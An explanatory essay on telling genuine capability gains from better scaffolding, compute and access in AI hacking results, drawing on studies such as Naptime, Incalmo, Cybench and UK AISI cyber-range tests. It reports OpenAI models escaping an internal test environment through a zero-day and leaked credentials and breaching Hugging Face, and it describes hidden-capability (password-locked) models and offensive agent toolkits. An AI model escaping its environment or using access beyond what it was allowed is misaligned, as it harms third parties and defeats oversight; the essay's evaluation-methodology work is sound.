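# Telling New Capability from Better Elicitation in AI Cyber Incidents

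## What an AI agent's hacking result depends on

An AI agent combines a language model with software that lets it act. The model proposes a command, the software runs it and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the task ends or the budget runs out. Security researchers use such agents to find flaws in programs and to rehearse break-ins, and AI companies measure how well their models do both. When an agent gets much further than expected, the model may be stronger than its predecessors, or better software, more computing effort or wider access may have brought out an ability that older models already had. Restricting the newest model can delay misuse if only that model has the ability, but not if people can already do the same with an older model they have.

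In July 2026, analysts faced the question of whether an AI agent's break-in showed a new ability or an old one given better conditions. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had reported the break-in without knowing which model was behind the agent, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, had carried out the break-in during an internal test of hacking skill. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks and had left off the classifiers that block such work in its products. The models had also used a great deal of computation to get out of the test environment.

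### The ingredients of a result

An AI agent's hacking result depends on several things, including the model. The *model* is the trained network. The *scaffold*, or harness, is the software that runs the model and gives it prompts, memory, tools and a loop in which to act. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a government-commissioned survey of research, defines a scaffold more broadly, as any additional software built around an AI system to help with a task, even a calculator app.

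An *affordance* is something the agent's surroundings let it do, such as reach the internet or use a credential. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a system's capabilities have some absolute limit, and its affordances partly determine how close it comes to that limit in a given setting. The *inference budget* is the amount of text, time, money or attempts the agent may use. Safeguards such as refusals and classifiers can make a model score far lower than it would without them. Human help, from choosing the target to phrasing the request well, also affects the result. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that performance varies substantially with prompts, tools, scaffolds, time and the user's expertise.

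The last factor is the difficulty of the target. Most published scores come from capture-the-flag exercises (CTFs), in which an attacker proves success by retrieving a hidden string, the flag, from a deliberately flawed system. These exercises are easy to score, and the attacker can be sure that a solution exists. Cybench, which British, EU and Australian evaluators ran in the joint exercise described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), consists of 40 professional-level CTF tasks. Developers still rely on CTFs. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) bases its assessment of offensive skill on 50 CTF challenges from the security firm Irregular.

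A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attack requires many linked steps. An agent that can do each step separately may still fail on a range because it loses track of what it has learned or runs out of budget before finishing.

A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. Finding one is a different kind of evidence from a capture-the-flag (CTF) score, because there is no published answer the model could have memorised. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, reports in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that nearly every company treats the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major sign of danger.

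The companies' danger thresholds combine these factors. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reproduces several. OpenAI's "Critical" level describes a model with tools that develops working zero-day exploits in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. Amazon's threshold describes what a moderately skilled person could do with the model's help. A model could meet Amazon's threshold and fall well short of OpenAI's simply because Amazon's allows for human involvement.

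### Ability, propensity and elicitation

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a definition from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, under which a system has the capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". This definition separates capability from *propensity*, which is what a model tends to do when it has the capability and the opportunity. A model that refuses every hacking request may still be very good at hacking. A *latent capability* is one that a model has but has not yet shown under the conditions tried.

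*Elicitation* means drawing out what a model can already do, by prompting, scaffolding, tools, more computation or light fine-tuning (a small amount of further training). The *elicitation gap* is the difference between a model's measured performance and the best performance anyone could get from it. Nobody observes that best performance directly, so any published gap is a minimum. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites scores of 33% with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on a software-engineering benchmark. The gap for the lightly elicited score was therefore at least 29 points.

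Published definitions agree on this core but differ in which techniques they include. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes elicitation experiments as ones that "unlock or enhance" a model's latent abilities after training. Its examples are prompts, tools, internet access, picking the best of many answers, agent scaffolds and groups of model instances that criticise each other; the list does not include fine-tuning. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, does include it. METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines target the capabilities that someone could reach "with plausible amounts of post-training enhancement", reasoning that a thief or an employee could fine-tune a model as well as prompt it.

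METR also sets a practical limit that AISI's wording lacks. In the evaluation protocol accompanying the guidelines, METR (2024) asks whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the score. An improvement that took a year of inspired engineering would not meet that test, even though it might use an ability the model had from the start.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu) defines elicitation more broadly still, as work to enhance a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances or effects in order to measure the full range likely to be attainable. It requires developers to be at least as skilled at elicitation as the relevant attackers. Under AISI's and the EU's definitions, giving an agent internet access can count as elicitation. Analysts reconstructing an incident usually want to separate internet access from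 better prompting, because the two have different remedies.

Whether a gain counts as new capability or better elicitation can depend on how fine-tuning is classified. On a mixed set of agent tasks, METR (2024) found that the raw GPT-4 network succeeded on about 5% and that OpenAI's later post-training raised this to 30%. METR treated the gain as enhancement of an existing model. But post-training changes the network, so anyone who defines a model by its trained weights could just as correctly call the result a better model. METR judged the post-training effect comparable to the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, and its own work on scaffolds and tools added only 8 points, which was not statistically significant. These figures do not support the claim in *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, that METR showed differences due to elicitation to be much larger than differences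 between model versions.

A scaffold can also go beyond drawing out a model's ability and supply ability the model lacks. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports a case study in which a very small model, working with its full supporting software, found all nine flaws planted in a program. It found none when the researchers switched off aids that they had partly built by hand. Calling those nine finds a latent capability of the model would stretch the term.

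### Three meanings of "capability jump"

An analyst who calls an event a capability jump may mean that the best result anyone can get from the new model exceeds the best anyone can get from the old one. They may also mean that progress has been faster than its earlier trend, or that the whole system of model, scaffold, access and people has done something no such system did before.

A new model can be stronger than its predecessor without being ahead of the trend. CSIS cites an AISI finding from May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks frontier models complete on their own had been doubling every few months. On a trend like that, a model that came out a few months after its predecessor and handled tasks twice as long would only be keeping pace. A plotted trend can also bend upwards without any stronger model, if evaluators adopt a better scaffold partway through.

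An AI system can do something no earlier system has done even if its model is unexceptional for its time. Jackson and colleagues recount the espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed in November 2025 to GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group, in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical operations. They describe the autonomy as unprecedented. That claim is about the whole operation, including its human organisers, tools and choice of victims, and doesn't establish whether the model could do more at its best than the previous model could.

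OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in also mixes the meanings. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", but also said it confirmed in a real setting abilities that AISI's tests had already measured in models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both can be true if the incident was a first for a whole system but showed nothing unexpected about the model, at least for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What each explanation predicts

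The competing explanations make different predictions about what would happen if someone reran the event with one ingredient changed.

If a change in the model explains a new result, older models should fail when given the same scaffold, affordances, budget, safeguard settings and target. Their failures last year are not enough evidence, because last year's scores usually also reflect last year's scaffold and budget. Comparing those scores with a new result compares whole systems, so it provides little information about the models themselves.

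If the change was in elicitation, older models should succeed once they get the new scaffold or the larger budget. The new model should also lose much of its advantage under the old conditions.

If an agent succeeded because its access changed, the attack should have required only ordinary skill. For example, an older agent or a moderately competent person with the same access could also have found a working password on a public page and logged in. Access alone doesn't explain the result if the attack also required an unusually difficult step. OpenAI's models exploited a zero-day to get out of their test environment and also used publicly exposed credentials, so the model may explain one stage of an attack and its access another.

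A change in propensity would also mean that ordinary skill was enough, but the evidence would be different. The older model would have had the ability and opportunity to act but did not, perhaps because it refused or because it treated the edge of the test environment as a limit it should not cross. It should then behave like the newer model once its refusals are removed or it is explicitly assigned the same steps in a safe replica. If it still fails while plainly attempting the task, propensity does not fully explain the difference.

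### Why a failed test does not prove that an ability is absent

The first of these predictions requires older models to fail, and a failure is weak evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that the absence of a capability is especially hard to establish because success depends heavily on the particular examples in a test and on how the tester asks.

METR sorts failures by how easily someone could fix them. "Spurious" failures have little to do with ability. For example, the agent's code may accidentally cut off the task instructions, or the model may refuse on ethical grounds or submit an unchecked answer with most of its budget unused. "Real" failures have no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea. "Tradeoffs" have a fix that helps on one kind of task but hurts on another. Even a "real" failure does not prove that the model lacks the ability,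 since METR allows that a better scaffold than anyone has yet built might prevent it. METR had not tested whether the categories are valid, and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

An agent's result also depends on chance. METR found that success can vary a lot between repeated runs with identical agents and prompts. Suppose a model has an independent one-in-twenty chance of succeeding at a task on each attempt. That rate can be enough for a patient attacker, but a tester who runs the model ten times has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of seeing only failures. The tester would need 59 straight failures to conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in twenty, and the conclusion would hold only for that scaffold, budget and target.

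An older model's failures are some evidence that only the new model can do a task. They are stronger evidence when a second team has tried hard to improve the older model's score and failed, which is a check METR recommends. But even a long run of failures only makes the claim more likely, while one genuine success by an older model refutes it. A success doesn't demonstrate the ability if the model saw the solution in training or found it during the test.

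### Why credit sometimes cannot be divided

Even with perfect measurements, the question "how much was the model and how much was the scaffold?" may have no single answer. The trouble arises when a scaffold helps only strong models, for example by organising a long attack that a weak model could not sustain anyway. Take these invented success rates:

| | Simple scaffold | Advanced scaffold |
|---|---|---|
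| Old model | 10% | 12% |
| New model | 20% | 60% |

Moving from the old model with the simple scaffold to the new model with the advanced one adds 50 points. Changing only the model adds 10 points and changing only the scaffold adds 2, so the other 38 appear only when both change. The split therefore depends on the order of the changes. The model is credited with 10 points if it is changed first and 48 if it is changed second, and the scaffold gets the rest. An analyst can average the two orders, which gives the model 29 points and the scaffold 21, but that average is a convention that no experiment could confirm.

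Developers also tend to tune a scaffold on the strongest model they have, which biases comparisons in that model's favour. METR acknowledged that its own study may have overestimated the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, because it put most of its effort into the GPT-4 agents and largely reused the same techniques for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A fair test of an older model would use a scaffold built around that model's weaknesses, but evaluators seldom have much reason to build one once better models exist.

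## Changing the scaffold while the model stays the same

An *ablation* removes or swaps one component of a system and keeps everything else fixed to measure that component's contribution. To test part of a scaffold, a researcher runs the same model on the same tasks with the same budget twice, once with a tool such as a debugger and once without it. If the model solves 70% of the tasks with the debugger and 50% without it, the debugger raised that model's score on those tasks by 20 percentage points. The gain could differ for another model, which might not know how to use the debugger or might not need it.

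Few published comparisons are that clean. Researchers often replace a whole scaffold at once, or compare many attempts with a new scaffold to a single attempt with an old one. Reported effects range from slight harm to a twentyfold improvement, partly because of the choice of baseline.

### Project Naptime

In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models. Two of its categories ask a model for an input that makes a small, artificially generated program misbehave. The models scored poorly, and Meta's researchers concluded that the models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the set-up was unrealistically hard. Meta put the whole program in the prompt and allowed the model to reply only with its answer, without written reasoning.

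Glazunov and Brand built a scaffold called Naptime. It let a model reason at length, look up parts of the program, run scripts and use a debugger, and it checked the model's answers automatically. They ran four models with Meta's original prompt and again with Naptime. These scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, allow 20 attempts per task in both conditions:

| Model | Buffer overflow, Meta's prompt | Buffer overflow, Naptime | Memory corruption, Meta's prompt | Memory corruption, Naptime |
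|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.58 |

The Naptime scaffold greatly raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on the buffer-overflow tests, but the size of the gain depends on how many attempts each side gets. Glazunov and Brand announced a gain of up to 20 times by comparing Meta's published score of 0.05, from one attempt, with Naptime's 1.00, which took several. With 20 attempts on each side, the gain is fivefold. With one attempt on each side, the score rose from 0.02 to 0.71, a larger ratio than the one they announced.

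For the memory-corruption tests, Glazunov and Brand added a standard tool that makes memory errors show up reliably as crashes. This alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score with Meta's prompt, from 0.16 to 0.32. They then noticed that some of the test programs had an easy crash that Meta had not intended. Removing it cut GPT-4 Turbo's best Naptime score from 0.76 to 0.55. The table shows results on the corrected tests, with the added tool in both conditions. On a single attempt at these tests, Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score only from 0.26 to 0.32 and lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 0.27 to 0.22, so most of Naptime's advantage here depended on repeated attempts.

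GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from the added tools on the buffer-overflow tests. Glazunov and Brand thought that a model needs a certain level of ability to benefit from a complex set of tools, since it has to chain several tool calls together without error. Their explanation is plausible, but another of their results weakens it. When they added one sentence telling the model that the program contained a vulnerability to exploit, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72, so much of its apparent weakness came from an unclear instruction. They expected the sentence to help GPT-3.5 Turbo too, but gave no score for it.

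Naptime changed the room for reasoning, the tools and the feedback together, so the experiment measured only their combined effect. Two years before the Hugging Face break-in, Glazunov and Brand also warned that isolated puzzles are far easier than real security research, and that such tools still needed substantial progress to affect a researcher's daily work.

### Removing one part at a time

To find out which part of a scaffold matters, researchers have to remove each part separately. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) does this for CTFAgent, a scaffold that adds two things to a basic command line: a module that retrieves relevant hints, and an environment where the model can use programs interactively. On InterCode CTF, a benchmark of 100 fairly easy tasks, the full agent solved 73 tasks. It solved 61 without the interactive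 environment and 59 without the hints.

The additions helped at different stages. Without the hints, the agent failed to identify the flaw on 24 tasks instead of 18. The interactive environment helped mainly after the agent had found a flaw and had to exploit it. The two losses can't be added to give a combined benefit of 26 points, because a task that needs both additions counts in each loss. On some tasks, the agent did worse with one addition than with neither.

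*EnIGMA* is another attempt to improve an agent through interactive tools, in this case a debugger and a tool for talking to a server, both of which stay open while the model works. The new tools and interfaces helped substantially across 390 CTF tasks from four benchmarks. However, models sometimes invented the output of a command instead of running it, which the paper calls soliloquizing. A better debugger doesn't help in a run where the model invents its output, so the measured value of a tool also depends on how reliably the model calls it.

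More tools can also make an agent worse. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) tested eight models on the 40 *Cybench* tasks with an agent that planned, kept a memory and ran shell commands. On the best models, they also tried versions that wrote only commands, kept a terminal session open, or had web search. *Cybench* reports that the open terminal and web search helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet but hurt GPT-4o.

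These effects were small. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 17.5% to 20%, while GPT-4o fell from 17.5% to between 10% and 15%. On 40 tasks, 2.5 points is one task. GPT-4o's starting point is also doubtful, because Zhang and colleagues list 17.5% as its score with step-by-step guidance and 12.5% as its score without. Measured from 12.5%, the extra tools would have left GPT-4o between one task worse and one task better. Later models have scored much higher. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% with ten attempts per task.

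Changing a model's output settings can also change its score, even when the tools stay the same. In *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, Shao, Rani and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on 50 CTF tasks in D-CIPHER, a system in which several agents divide up the planning and the work. They varied the maximum length of each response and two settings that control the randomness of the output, temperature and top-p. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 38 tasks with high randomness and a medium length limit, but about 32 to 34 at most lower values of top-p. GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks with the medium limit and 10 when the limit doubled.

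Shao and colleagues take Claude Sonnet 4's results as a sign that randomness helps strong models explore. But Claude Sonnet 4's best score in all three series comes from the default configuration, which the series share, so one lucky run could produce all three peaks. GPT-4.1's drop by half is harder to attribute to luck.

The same study used a language model as a judge to compare each attempt with an expert's written solution and label the reasons for failure. The most common label was a gap in knowledge, and poor delegation between the agents was among the rarest. This suggests that the models limited the system's performance more than D-CIPHER's way of organising them did. The evidence is weak, though, because a language model assigned the labels by reading another model's logs, and Shao and colleagues tested no other scaffold. The judge also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a higher overall score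 for method than Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though Pro solved 24 tasks and Flash solved 32.

### Incalmo

Scaffolds have also made a large difference in attacks on whole networks. For *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines each. One is modeled on the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax, in which attackers entered through unpatched web servers and copied data from 48 databases. An agent succeeded on a network if it captured at least one critical machine or data file in any of five attempts.

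Singer and colleagues first tried existing scaffolds on ten of the networks, and nearly all of them failed. The best was a plain command line with a prompt the researchers had written with an expert. In its logs from some of these networks, they found that 47–90% of the models' actions were irrelevant to the attack and that the models carried out 6–41% of the tasks incorrectly. Long command outputs also filled the models' working memory.

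They then built Incalmo, a layer between the model and the network. The model, which previously wrote commands, now chooses from five broad actions: scan a network, move to another machine, gain more privileges on a machine, search it for information, or copy data out. Conventional programs carry out the chosen action, taking any exploit they need from a library of known ones. Other services record what the agent has found and work out possible routes to a target.

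With Claude Sonnet 4 as the model, Incalmo succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks, compared with 3 for the plain command line. Incalmo succeeded in all five attempts on 28 networks, though it captured every critical asset on only 9. A successful attack took under an hour and cost at most $15 in model fees.

The choice of model mattered much less. With Incalmo, ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each succeeded on six to nine of the ten networks. The small Claude Haiku 3.5 with Incalmo emptied every database on the Equifax-like network, where the larger Sonnet 4 with a command line had reached only one. Singer and colleagues conclude that Incalmo's level of abstraction matters more than the size of the model. That was true on these networks, but one would expect it when the toolkit performs the most technical steps itself.

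Their removal tests show how much Incalmo was doing:

- When they replaced the five broad actions with 19 ready-made smaller ones, such as reading a file or exploiting one particular flaw, none of the ten models succeeded on any of the ten networks.
- When the models kept the broad actions but lost access to the record-keeping and route-finding services, they succeeded on one to five fewer networks.
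- When Claude Sonnet 3.5 took over all the work of the conventional programs, it failed on all three networks tried. When it took over only one kind of action, it could still succeed on all three, depending on which kind it was.

So a good deal of the ability that Incalmo displayed was never in the model, though the planning may have been. Caldera, a conventional attack tool with a library of over 1,000 actions and no language model, also made little progress on the ten networks, which suggests that a large library of actions isn't enough without something to choose sensibly among them. But Caldera differs from Incalmo in other ways. A closer test would keep Incalmo and replace the model with a simple fixed rule, but a language model did the planning in every version that Singer and colleagues tested.

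The networks also had no defenders, and all their flaws were publicly known. In a 2025 summary of an earlier version of the study, Anthropic added that the researchers had built some of Incalmo's tools with these scenarios in mind, and that threatening real networks would require new tools.

### What newer models did without Incalmo

Anthropic later ran its Claude models on nine networks from the same project with an ordinary command line and no Incalmo. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the test report for a model released in September 2025, at least one Claude model succeeded on four of the nine, and none succeeded on the other five. Sonnet 4.5 equalled or beat the earlier models on almost every measure and succeeded on a type of network where every earlier Claude model had failed.

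The Equifax-like network has the most complete set of results. This table combines Singer and colleagues' findings with Anthropic's. An empty cell means neither published a result.

| Model | Command line only | With Incalmo |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Failed | Took data from every database |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Failed | Took data from all 48 databases |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Took data from one database server | Took data from all 48 databases |
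| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Succeeded in 2 of 5 attempts | |

Anthropic's step-by-step comparison from 2026 shows how the attempts differed. With only a command line, Sonnet 3.5 searched its own machine, concluded that its environment was too restricted and stopped without finding a target. Sonnet 4.5 recognised the vulnerable web software, recalled the published flaw and wrote a working exploit for it. How much data it then took is less clear. The comparison lists "2+ database files" for Sonnet 4.5, against 48 for Sonnet 3.5 with Incalmo. But the accompanying post, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, says Sonnet 4.5 could take all the simulated personal data. Both could be true if one attempt went much better than another.

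This is the clearest published case of a newer model gaining some of the ability that a scaffold had given an older one. With standard tools, Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes do work that Sonnet 3.5 could do only through Incalmo. Someone investigating a real break-in of this kind could not tell from the stolen data alone whether the attacker had a new model with ordinary tools or an older model with a specialised toolkit. On this network, the older model with the toolkit was probably more dangerous.

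However, only part of the toolkit's advantage has moved into the model. Without the toolkit, Sonnet 4.5 failed in three of its five attempts on the Equifax-like network, and Anthropic found that it could make no meaningful progress on five of the nine networks. The results don't include Sonnet 4.5 with Incalmo, so it is unclear whether the toolkit's value has shrunk by a little or a lot. If Sonnet 4.5 could capture all nine networks with Incalmo, the toolkit would still account for five of them.

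According to Anthropic, Sonnet 3.5 already had the strategic reasoning but lacked the technical knowledge and the persistence to solve problems on its own. In one of Singer and colleagues' removal tests, however, the models failed when they had to assemble an attack from 19 small actions, even though the technical work was still done for them. The older models could evidently plan in five broad moves but not in many small ones, so Sonnet 4.5 had probably improved at planning as well as at writing exploits.

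Some of the improvement may also come from recall. Anthropic points out that the flaw on the Equifax-like network has been public since 2017, and Singer and colleagues warned that developers might end up training models on the networks once they were released. There's no direct evidence that Sonnet 4.5 was trained on them. The difference would matter little to an attacker whose target had a well-known flaw, but recall would not help against a zero-day.

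The other recent comparisons contain no evidence that scaffolds have stopped mattering. *Towards CSI* (Obvious-Language4462, 2026), a study summarised on Reddit under that pseudonym, ran one model, alias2-mini, in five hacking scaffolds on 33 Cybench tasks. No scaffold was best on every task. A system that combined different scaffolds and let them share their findings solved 19 of the 33, more than any single scaffold did. Part of that gain could come from having several tries at each task, although the combined system also finished faster.

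*Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem*, by the security company depthfirst, gives a rough sense of how the model and the scaffold compare. The company reports beating the previous best result on CyberGym, a benchmark built on known flaws in real software, by about 90%, and credits both its choice of models and its agent design. With its basic agent, changing the model from Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-5 raised the score from about 22% to 30% on a development set of 50 tasks, a difference of about four tasks. depthfirst sells such agents, so it has an interest in concluding that design matters.

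Whether scaffolds matter less for newer models probably depends on what the scaffold provides. Incalmo supplied exploits and technical routines, and a scaffold like that loses value once the model can produce them itself. Naptime mostly helped the model reason, experiment and check its work, and stronger models gained the most from it in the buffer-overflow tests. The Incalmo comparison ends with Sonnet 4.5, which was more than a year old by December 2026, so it can't establish how much scaffolds matter for later models.

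### How much a test can miss

All of these scores are minimums for what the models could do. In the Princeton-led study *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) asked how much more an attacker could get cheaply. They started with the freely available model Qwen2.5-Coder (32 billion parameters) and an existing hacking scaffold, which together solved 58% of 36 InterCode CTF tasks on a single attempt. They then limited themselves to eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, costing less than $36, with no help from experts or stronger models.

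Within that budget they compared five kinds of change: more attempts, more steps per attempt, revised prompts, a revised workflow, and further training of the model on its own successes. Revising the prompt after each failure worked best, improving on the baseline by more than 40%, which would mean solving over 81% of the tasks. Making more attempts or allowing more steps also brought significant gains.

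The 40% figure overstates what better prompting did on its own, because the baseline had one attempt per task and the improved agent had several. The gains were greatest where the agent could start over after a failure. An attacker can do that when studying a copy of a program, but often not on a live system that locks accounts or blocks intruders. The tasks came from a competition for high-school students, so the result is weak evidence of what an attacker could achieve with $36 against a hard target.

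Still, after this study it is hard to accept a low score from a lightly tuned agent as the model's limit. Wei and colleagues listed seven earlier evaluations, including some by OpenAI, Anthropic and the British and American government institutes, and none varied more than two of the five things. They recommend that evaluators at least keep raising the number of attempts and steps until the score stops improving, and show that it has stopped.

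Nobody knows the true limit of an ordinary model, so researchers have built models whose hidden ability they know in advance. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes how they collect answers to the same problems from a weak model and a strong one, then train a new model to give the strong answers when the prompt contains a certain password and the weak answers otherwise. Most of the weak examples contain a wrong password, which teaches the model to give the strong answers only for the right one.

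An evaluator can then try to raise the model's score without using the password. The gap between the resulting score and the score with the password measures how much of the hidden capability the evaluator's method missed. Password-locked models are therefore useful for checking an elicitation method before anyone relies on it to declare a model safe.

The check is limited for hacking. A password-locked model has the complete skill, which its trainers deliberately hid behind a barrier. Sonnet 3.5 failed on the Equifax-like network for a different reason, because it could choose sensible broad moves but could not carry them out with a command line. A method that reliably gets past a password might still miss an ability that appears only when somebody builds the right tools.

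## More tokens, more attempts and more agents

An AI agent can achieve more with the same model and scaffold if its operator uses more compute, whether by repeating attempts, letting each attempt run longer or running several agents at once. Any of these can produce a result that nobody had seen from that model before, so an analyst needs to know how much compute a success took before attributing it to a stronger model.

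### Repeated attempts

If each independent try succeeds with probability *p*, then all *k* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds on 2% of its tries at a task will succeed at least once in 50 tries about 64% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), and at least once in 200 tries about 98% of the time.

Repeated attempts help attackers only if they can tell which one worked. Wei and colleagues point out that hackers usually can, because they either gain access or don't.

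Real attempts are not fully independent, partly because a live target can change in response to them, for instance by locking an account. In such cases Wei and colleagues allow the attacker only one attempt.

Attempts also resemble one another because the same model makes them. If the model misreads a piece of code once, it may misread it every time. Wei and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained a model on its own successful runs. With longer training, it did better on a single try at the practice tasks, but its solutions became less varied and its score over many tries fell. Dependence between attempts can also help, as when an agent uses each failure to revise its prompt.

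Another common error is to put a benchmark's average score into the formula. Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, and a model solves one on 50% of tries and the other on 0.01%. Its average score is about 25%, so the formula gives a 94% success rate after ten tries. The true rate is about 50%, because in ten tries the model will almost certainly solve the easy task but is still very unlikely to solve the hard one.

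*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) found this pattern in data on mathematics problems and on attempts to get past models' safety training. On each problem, the chance that every try would fail fell exponentially with the number of tries, as the formula predicts. The average over all problems improved much more slowly when enough of them had a tiny chance of success. So a benchmark score, even one reported with the number of tries, doesn't determine how much more tries would help against a particular target.

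### Longer attempts

AI companies and evaluators usually measure the length of an attempt in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two cyber ranges, a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose log-linearly with the token budget, with no plateau up to the largest budget tested. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the operator.

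Newer models also did better at the same budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps on the corporate network, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. If the full 59% gain from a tenfold budget applied to both models, Opus 4.6 would complete nearly 6 more steps, compared with the 8.1-step gap between the models at 10 million tokens. GPT-4o would still complete fewer than three steps in total, so extra tokens alone could not have brought it to Opus 4.6's level on this range.

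The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps. On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the 7 steps, and no run got past the third step.

"Log-linear" means that each time the budget is multiplied by the same factor, the score rises by about the same amount. Going from 10 million to 20 million tokens helps about as much as going from 50 million to 100 million. Suppose an old model solves 20% of a set of tasks with 1 million tokens and gains 10 percentage points from every tenfold increase, while a new model solves 30% with 1 million. With 10 million tokens, the old model matches the new model's score at 1 million. An analyst who sees only that an agent succeeded cannot tell whether it used a new model with a small budget or an old model with a large one.

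The analyst doesn't need an exact token count, though. In this invented example, misjudging the budget by a factor of two shifts the expected score by only 3 points, compared with 20 points for a factor of a hundred. An estimate within a factor of ten, perhaps based on the length of the attack or the attacker's bills, would rule out some explanations.

Real curves are less tidy than the example because newer models tend to gain more from a larger budget. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security firm Irregular report tests of models from before and during November 2025 on their private hacking tasks. The older models improved with larger budgets, but the newer ones improved more. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. To help the models use that many tokens, AISI also gave them a tool that condensed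 their earlier work to fit in their working memory. AISI says it cannot precisely separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. A larger budget might have helped much less without that tool.

A follow-up qualifies the finding that there is no plateau. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) looked at five models on the corporate range, with up to 100 million tokens each. Three were still improving at the token limit. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. The newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had levelled off near the top, and AISI has since reported that it finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. A plateau like Sonnet 4.5's helps with attribution because, if an attack goes well beyond the point where an older model stopped improving, more tokens in the same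 scaffold are unlikely to explain it, although a better scaffold still could.

A small token budget can also hide an ability completely. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model could finish the corporate range with fewer than 30 million tokens. Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed grew roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A task that would take that person an hour takes an agent millions of tokens. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which lowers AISI's time-horizon estimates.

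McFadyen and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of tokens is better used on one long attempt or several short ones. They used five benchmarks outside security, of which the closest to hacking is TerminalBench, where a model works at a command line. With 10 million tokens in total, one long attempt succeeded 65.7% of the time on average, while at least one of ten short attempts succeeded 72.0% of the time. Splitting the tokens helped only once the total passed some point above 5 million, and it lowered Opus 4.6's success rate even at 10 million.

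On the corporate range, splitting 100 million tokens into ten attempts would give each attempt 10 million, far short of the 30 million needed to finish. The repeated-attempts formula still holds, but *p* is practically zero for attempts this short.

### The cost of a search and the cost of a hit

The run that finds a flaw can cost far less than the whole search. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used the model to look for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost under $50, but the whole search took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000.

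Carlini and colleagues warn that the $50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", since nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The figure roughly covers the successful run alone, so an attacker starting from nothing would have to pay for the rest of the search as well.

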